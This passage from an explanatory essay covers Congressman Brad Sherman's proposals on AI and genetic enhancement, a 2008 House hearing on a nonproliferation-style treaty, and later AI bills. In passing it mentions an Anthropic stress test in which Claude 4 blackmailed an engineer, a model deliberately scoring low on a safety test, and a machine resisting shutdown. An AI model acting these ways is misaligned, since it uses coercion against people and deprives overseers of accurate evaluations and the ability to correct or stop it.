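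Sherman's colleagues George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan have proposed a more modest bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, under which NIST would track how far AI systems are building their own successors. Whitesides's office says Washington is "flying blind" about how fast companies are handing over this work. Investigators could learn a good deal by asking companies who designed an experiment, who wrote the code and who checked the result. They could do this without settling whether the machine wanted anything, but they wouldn't learn the answer to that question, which Sherman cares about most.

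### "Virtually nothing"

Sherman's office justifies the bill by saying that "virtually no research is being done" on keeping AI from becoming self-aware with its own objectives. It says the little research companies do on preventing harm to society deals with moderate, short-term problems such as privacy.

That is wrong about what the companies study. They have researched how to read models' internal activity, and Anthropic ran a stress test in which its Claude 4 blackmailed an engineer. Neither has much to do with privacy. Governments have paid for research too. In April 2023, four days before Sherman proposed his 10 percent, the British government announced an initial £100 million for a taskforce that later became its AI Security Institute. Not all of that money was for catastrophic risks, but it is far more than "a few million". In the United States, federal evaluators already work with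 leading laboratories, which is why Whitesides and Harrigan want those evaluators to ask about self-improvement.

The claim holds up much better as one about proportions. If the world spent $1 billion a year on preventing AI catastrophes and $1 trillion on making AI more powerful, the first amount would be 0.1 percent of the second, a hundredth of the share Sherman asked for in 2023.

His suspicion of voluntary efforts also has some support. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received the promised share.

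Sherman attributes the companies' neglect to self-interest, saying that Silicon Valley billionaires gain nothing by paying for this research. He overstates this, because customers don't want an agent that ignores instructions or deceives them, so companies have a commercial reason to make their products controllable. But that reason is weakest for the disasters Sherman has in mind. A company that caused one would suffer only a small part of the harm, and one that paid to prevent one would share the benefit with everybody, including its competitors. Governments usually pay for things whose benefits are shared this widely, and Sherman would have a stronger case if he made this argument and dropped the claim that nobody is doing anything.

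### Pauses and bans

Sherman doesn't expect anyone to stop building AI while the research catches up. In 2023, Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others called for a six-month pause. Sherman told the House it wouldn't happen, because China would not stop and American corporations saw big profits. He also thought a pause "wouldn't accomplish much" after at least 23 wasted years. At UCLA he joked that the pause had "lasted six minutes" and predicted that anyone who proposed another would be told that China would go ahead anyway.

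These are arguments that a pause is unlikely and that a short one would be useless, but neither shows that a long pause would be a bad idea. The claim that a pause is unlikely has also become less certain since his speech. By September 2026, people in industry and government were calling for a pause on the most advanced development, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). But these calls are far from an agreement, and China would still have to be persuaded.

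That month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further than Sherman had. MeriTalk reported that their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit developing or deploying superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until Congress established federal safety rules. The bill would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

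Sherman's bill would let companies keep building while researchers looked for warning signs, whereas the ban proposed by Sanders and Casar would make them stop first. The ban would give officials a power to act that Sherman's programme lacks, but they would still need some of the same measurements to decide which systems it covered. A vague definition could outlaw ordinary products, while a narrow one could miss a dangerous model that scored low on the chosen test, perhaps deliberately. Supporters of the ban therefore have good reason to want Sherman's research as well.

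Sherman gave his UCLA address three months before ABC News and Roll Call reported on the ban, so he didn't comment on it there. He does support some prohibitions. In his 2023 floor speech, he wanted rules to stop genetic engineers from making anyone smarter than the average person. Read literally, such rules would forbid parents from engineering a child even slightly smarter than average, although roughly half of all children are smarter than average without engineering. He proposed no such limit for computers. The difference makes some sense given his belief that anything made from DNA will be ambitious and that a computer may not be. It may also be commercial, since nobody is yet making trillions of dollars from genetically engineered mammals.

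Sherman's stated aim is harder to reconcile with a bill that only funds research. He asked the graduates to help ensure that "the power of intelligence remains a human monopoly." A superintelligent computer would end that monopoly even if it had no ambition and sat under a small box that worked perfectly.

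## The 2008 hearing, the treaty idea and how others responded

An American law can't prevent the creation of something smarter than humans if other countries remain free to build or breed it. Sherman's answer is a treaty, and he discussed the difficulties at length in a hearing he chaired on 19 June 2008.

### How the subject reached his subcommittee

The hearing took place in the Foreign Affairs subcommittee on terrorism, nonproliferation and trade. The transcript is the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Genetics and Other Human Modification Technologies* (2008). Sherman said he thought he had lost the right to discuss engineered intelligence in committee when he left the Science Committee. He had been waiting for a foreign policy scholar to make the subject relevant to his new post.

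Jamie Metzl of the Asia Society, an organisation that promotes ties between Asia and the United States, did so in spring 2008. His article "Brave New World War" proposed international controls on genetic engineering, perhaps modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The journal that published it, Democracy (2008), announced that the article had "compelled" the subcommittee to hold a hearing. Sherman needed little persuading after eight years of raising the subject, but the article gave him a reason that suited a nonproliferation subcommittee.

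That reason applied to genes but not to computers. In his opening remarks, Sherman listed super-soldiers, super-intelligence and super-animals, and placed supercomputers "just outside the scope of today's hearings". He was less strict about scope in his prepared statement, where he called engineered intelligence of both kinds "more explosive than even the spread of nuclear weapons". The statement also includes his assurance that humanity would have "far more than six years" to think, so that line predates his 2013 revision of the keynote.

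None of the four witnesses was there to discuss AI itself. Nigel Cameron, who studied the ethics of new technologies, came closest to the subject when he said that connecting human brains to machine intelligence might become the most significant question of the century.

Sherman wanted to start early. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had arrived 25 years after Hiroshima, and he doubted that the world would again have that long between a technology's first dramatic effect and the need for controls. He thought controls would probably have to come before the technology, and he expected building a consensus to take at least a decade.

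### Metzl's bargain

Metzl asked the subcommittee to imagine that some countries started enhancing their citizens. Other countries could do nothing and risk falling behind, start their own programmes, try to force the first countries to stop, or agree on rules with them. He considered rules an imperfect solution but probably the best one.

Under the NPT, most states give up nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Metzl suggested a similar exchange in which countries with advanced genetics would share basic science with countries that accepted common rules. The rules might ban reproductive cloning and engineered changes that pass to a person's children. A committee of experts and ethicists would report every year on what each country was doing, and member countries would periodically renegotiate the list of abuses. A country that allowed violations would have to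 stop them or face sanctions, which could include losing some of the benefits.

Sherman did not want anyone to draft this treaty yet because, he said, the science was too immature and somebody might think of a better model. He also described several problems with it. People who opposed genetic research altogether might use the treaty to suppress it, and private groups might work from ships in international waters. Countries pushing ahead, such as Britain and Singapore, would stay out unless the rules were very permissive. This last problem is serious because the threat of losing shared science matters least to the countries that produce it.

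Ed Royce, the subcommittee's senior Republican, expected a consensus to be harder to reach than the one behind the NPT, which he said was already fraying. He thought enforcement might be impossible. He also asked whether the United States really wanted an international committee to oversee it.

Richard Hayes was more hopeful. He ran the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns for oversight of human genetic technologies and had surveyed the policies of 192 countries. Of the 30 members of the OECD, mostly rich countries, 97 percent had banned reproductive cloning, 83 percent had banned inheritable genetic modification and 77 percent had banned genetic screening for non-medical purposes. Most countries in the world had no policy.

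Hayes's figures show that many governments disliked the same practices, but not that they would accept inspectors or keep their bans once a rival gained an advantage. Metzl's written testimony cited the United Nations' attempt to negotiate a binding treaty against reproductive cloning, which began in 2002 and failed because some countries wanted to ban all cloning while others wanted to keep it for research. In 2005 the General Assembly adopted only a nonbinding declaration, by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Governments agreed about cloned babies and still couldn't produce a treaty, so Royce had good reason to doubt that they would produce one on intelligence.

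### Where Sherman would draw the line

The members left to vote, and Sherman was the only one who spoke after the break. He spent the rest of the hearing working out his own treaty with three of the witnesses.

He began by separating two reasons to object to another country's science. It might violate human rights, or it might threaten American security. Sherman, who is bald, said that if Singapore tried to breed out baldness, he would personally regard it as genocide, but it would not endanger the United States. For a security treaty, he proposed an "absolute red line" at making any animal more intelligent than its kind or enhancing any human above the human average, with intelligence as his main concern.

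Sherman called this line very permissive. It would let doctors repair a heart that was going to fail at 40, and treat people with severe intellectual disabilities. But an average is an awkward limit because it rises as people use the treatment. Suppose half of a population scores 90 on an intelligence test and the other half scores 110, for an average of 100. If doctors raise everyone in the lower half to 100, the average becomes 105, and they may then raise the same people to 105. The average would approach 110 but never pass it, so the rule would still prevent anyone from engineering a mind beyond the existing human range, which was what Sherman most wanted.

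The rule for animals has a different problem, which is that intelligence is hard to measure. Sherman noted that dogs were guarding the building by sniffing for explosives. He accepted that countries would never agree to give up better dogs, but hoped they might agree not to increase the dogs' intelligence. Paul Billings, a geneticist who ran a diagnostics company, replied that researchers already claimed to have made laboratory animals more intelligent, but had measured this by how quickly the animals learned a maze. An inspector would need a much better test to tell a more intelligent dog from one that was easier to train.

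### Eight inches from the gold

After the break, Sherman took up Royce's complaint that countries could go as far as the NPT allows and then leave the treaty. As some governments read the NPT, a country without nuclear weapons may run every stage of making nuclear fuel, so it can get within a few months of a bomb while obeying the law. Sherman compared this to Fort Knox, where the United States keeps much of its gold. He said the guards there don't let visitors come within eight inches of a gold bar and then trust the law to stop them from grabbing it.

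Sherman asked how a treaty on biology could keep countries a safe distance from the line. Metzl did not think it could. "Knowledge finds a way," he said, and scientists would describe their research as a way to eliminate diseases, often truthfully. He would therefore restrict how people used the science but leave most of the research alone. Sherman said this was nearly the opposite of what either of them would want for uranium, since nobody would let a country enrich it to 95 percent out of curiosity. He was "a little scared" of a treaty that trusted countries with everything except the last step.

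Hayes said he had no answer, but he thought Sherman had found one of the most critical problems. Once countries agreed on a line, they would still have to decide how large a safety margin to leave in front of it. He wanted a detailed study of the research before anyone tried.

The margin matters more when a country gains quickly from crossing the line. A state that secretly finishes a bomb can threaten its neighbours at once, but engineered children would take about 20 years to grow up, which would give other countries time to respond. Metzl's approach is therefore more reasonable for engineering people than for uranium.

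Billings doubted that the threat deserved this much attention. He told Sherman that a new gun in another country was probably a much bigger danger to American lives than biotechnology that was very unlikely to work. He did worry about engineered germs and toxins, but thought governments could regulate them much like other weapons. Sherman agreed that today's science could not do what he feared, and said he would not ask for even 1 percent of the money or attention that went to ordinary weapons. But a few minutes earlier he had told Hayes that the most likely outcome of these technologies was that what we consider human would not be the dominant species by the end of the century, which is hard to reconcile with asking for so little.

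### From genes to AI

Sherman's decade has passed, and governments still have not agreed on a treaty of this kind. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He said he wanted to protect them from HIV, so Metzl was right about how people would describe such work. A Chinese court sent He to prison in 2019, under national law. Metzl later served on a World Health Organization committee that recommended standards for editing human genes, but countries are free to ignore them.

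In June 2026 Sherman raised the treaty again, telling UCLA graduates that the NPT "might well be a model for controlling these technologies", according to his office. He said he had held hearings on "that very subject" in 2008. By "these technologies" he now meant AI as well as genetic engineering, but the 2008 hearing had set computers aside.

The NPT suits AI better than it suits genetics in one respect. Companies train the most powerful models on enormous numbers of specialised chips, in data centres that inspectors could find about as easily as a uranium plant. Sherman noted in 2008 that the NPT sorts countries into classes, so that a few can make nuclear fuel for the rest, and he wasn't sure this could be done in biology. With AI, a few countries could run the largest data centres and sell the others access. But a finished model is a file that a thief can copy, and engineers keep finding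 ways to train equally good models with less computing. If a model needs 100,000 chips today and methods become three times as efficient every year, an equally good one will need only about 1,200 chips in four years. The margin of safety that Sherman wanted would shrink each year unless the treaty's limits fell too. It would also need to be larger than for genetics, because a state that crossed the line could use the result at once.

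The NPT also lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, which makes it a poor match for Sherman's fear. He thinks an ambitious machine, unlike a bomb, could act on its own and displace the people who built it. If so, no country can safely have one, and an exact copy of the NPT might exempt the countries most likely to build it. In 2008, Sherman asked Metzl why he had not started from the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans a whole class of weapons for everyone. Metzl replied that he was no expert on either treaty, but that the NPT dealt with a technology that people also wanted for good purposes. An AI treaty would need the convention's universal ban, the NPT's shared benefits, and inspectors, which the convention doesn't have.

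Near the end of the hearing, Sherman asked whether the United States should negotiate after gaining a large lead or while it might not have one. Hayes favoured negotiating at once. Sherman seems to have come to the same view, because he told the graduates to ask how to work with all nations rather than how to beat China.

### "Cheap derision"

Sherman has expected ridicule since 2000, when his staff warned him that he would look weird. He put his speech from that year into the record of the 2008 hearing, which he opened by saying that mockery was the easiest response to the subject. He asked anyone who disagreed with him not to substitute "cheap derision for serious discussion".

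He then made many jokes himself. He said that Hannibal's elephants would have been better if somebody had genetically engineered them, that *Planet of the Apes* would have been a better film with genetic engineering in it, and that animals would demand the minimum wage. The jokes may have kept people listening for three hours, but they made it easier to treat the subject as a curiosity.

Sherman's colleagues took the hearing seriously. He had feared that he would be the "one bald guy" on his side of the table, but several members came. Royce called the subject the opening stages of "a very grave proliferation issue". David Wu, a Democrat from Oregon, listed intentional genetic manipulation, nuclear war and extreme climate change as his top three threats to humanity's long-term survival. The hearing was about genes, however, so we can infer little from these remarks about their views on intelligent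 computers.

Andrew Leonard was more amused in Salon's *A human-animal hybrid nonproliferation treaty?* (2008). He wrote that his eyes started to roll when the hearing reached eternal life and an "end to scarcity", ideas that came from Cameron, who was describing other people's projections. Leonard found the central question fascinating, but he wished the politicians luck and concluded that research the United States refused to do would go elsewhere. He did not name Sherman, who had closed the hearing with almost the same thought, "if we do not do it, they will", but saw it as the reason for a treaty.

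Even a friendly account was imprecise about what Sherman had said. The Center for Genetics and Society, Hayes's organisation, reported that panelists had described supersoldiers, superintelligence, superanimals and supercomputers as a possible progression of genetic research. The list was Sherman's, and he had mentioned supercomputers only to set them aside.

### The book and the dropped ball

In January 2026 Sherman held up a copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at a congressional hearing. According to one viewer's rough transcript, he said the AI companies were "not really focused on the issue raised by this book". He recommended the book and added that "the title tells it all".

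The occasion may have been *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on 14 January 2026. The witnesses were Matt Pottinger and Jon Finer, both former deputy national security advisers, and Oren Cass, chief economist of the think tank American Compass. If that was the hearing, Sherman's prop suited the topic, since the book's argument is that nobody wins such a race.

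But the title makes a stronger claim than Sherman does, because it rules out a harmless superhuman AI, which he still considers possible. Sherman's office also uses the title to summarise the risk on the page for his bill, which would let companies keep building.

The gesture made him better known among people who work on the risks of AI. It inspired *What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong by zroe1, who spent a few hundred dollars having Anthropic's Claude research the position of every current member of Congress on AI. zroe1 warned that such summaries are subjective and noisy.

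In an online discussion of the hearing, one person took the display as evidence that the book was working, because somebody in power could hold it up. That gives the book too much credit for Sherman's opinions, which he had held for a quarter of a century. Another person quoted his 2007 keynote and asked how they had never heard of him when he had been in Congress all that time.

One person who replied called this "a major dropped ball" and explained that people in the field had mostly ruled out political advocacy, so nobody was getting to know members of Congress. They added, however, that several organisations had contacted Sherman's office in recent years. Another person thought the deeper problem was that only a handful of people had worked seriously on AI risk for most of two decades, so they were bound to miss most opportunities.

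They probably did miss something useful, because Sherman could call witnesses as a subcommittee chairman. Steve Omohundro had given his talk about the chess robot a few months before the 2008 hearing, and an AI researcher called as a witness could have told Sherman that a machine might resist being turned off even without a survival instinct.

Finding him sooner is much less likely to have produced a law. The Science Committee had already refused in 2003 to reserve money for his concerns, and a subcommittee chairman can hold a hearing without winning any votes for a bill.
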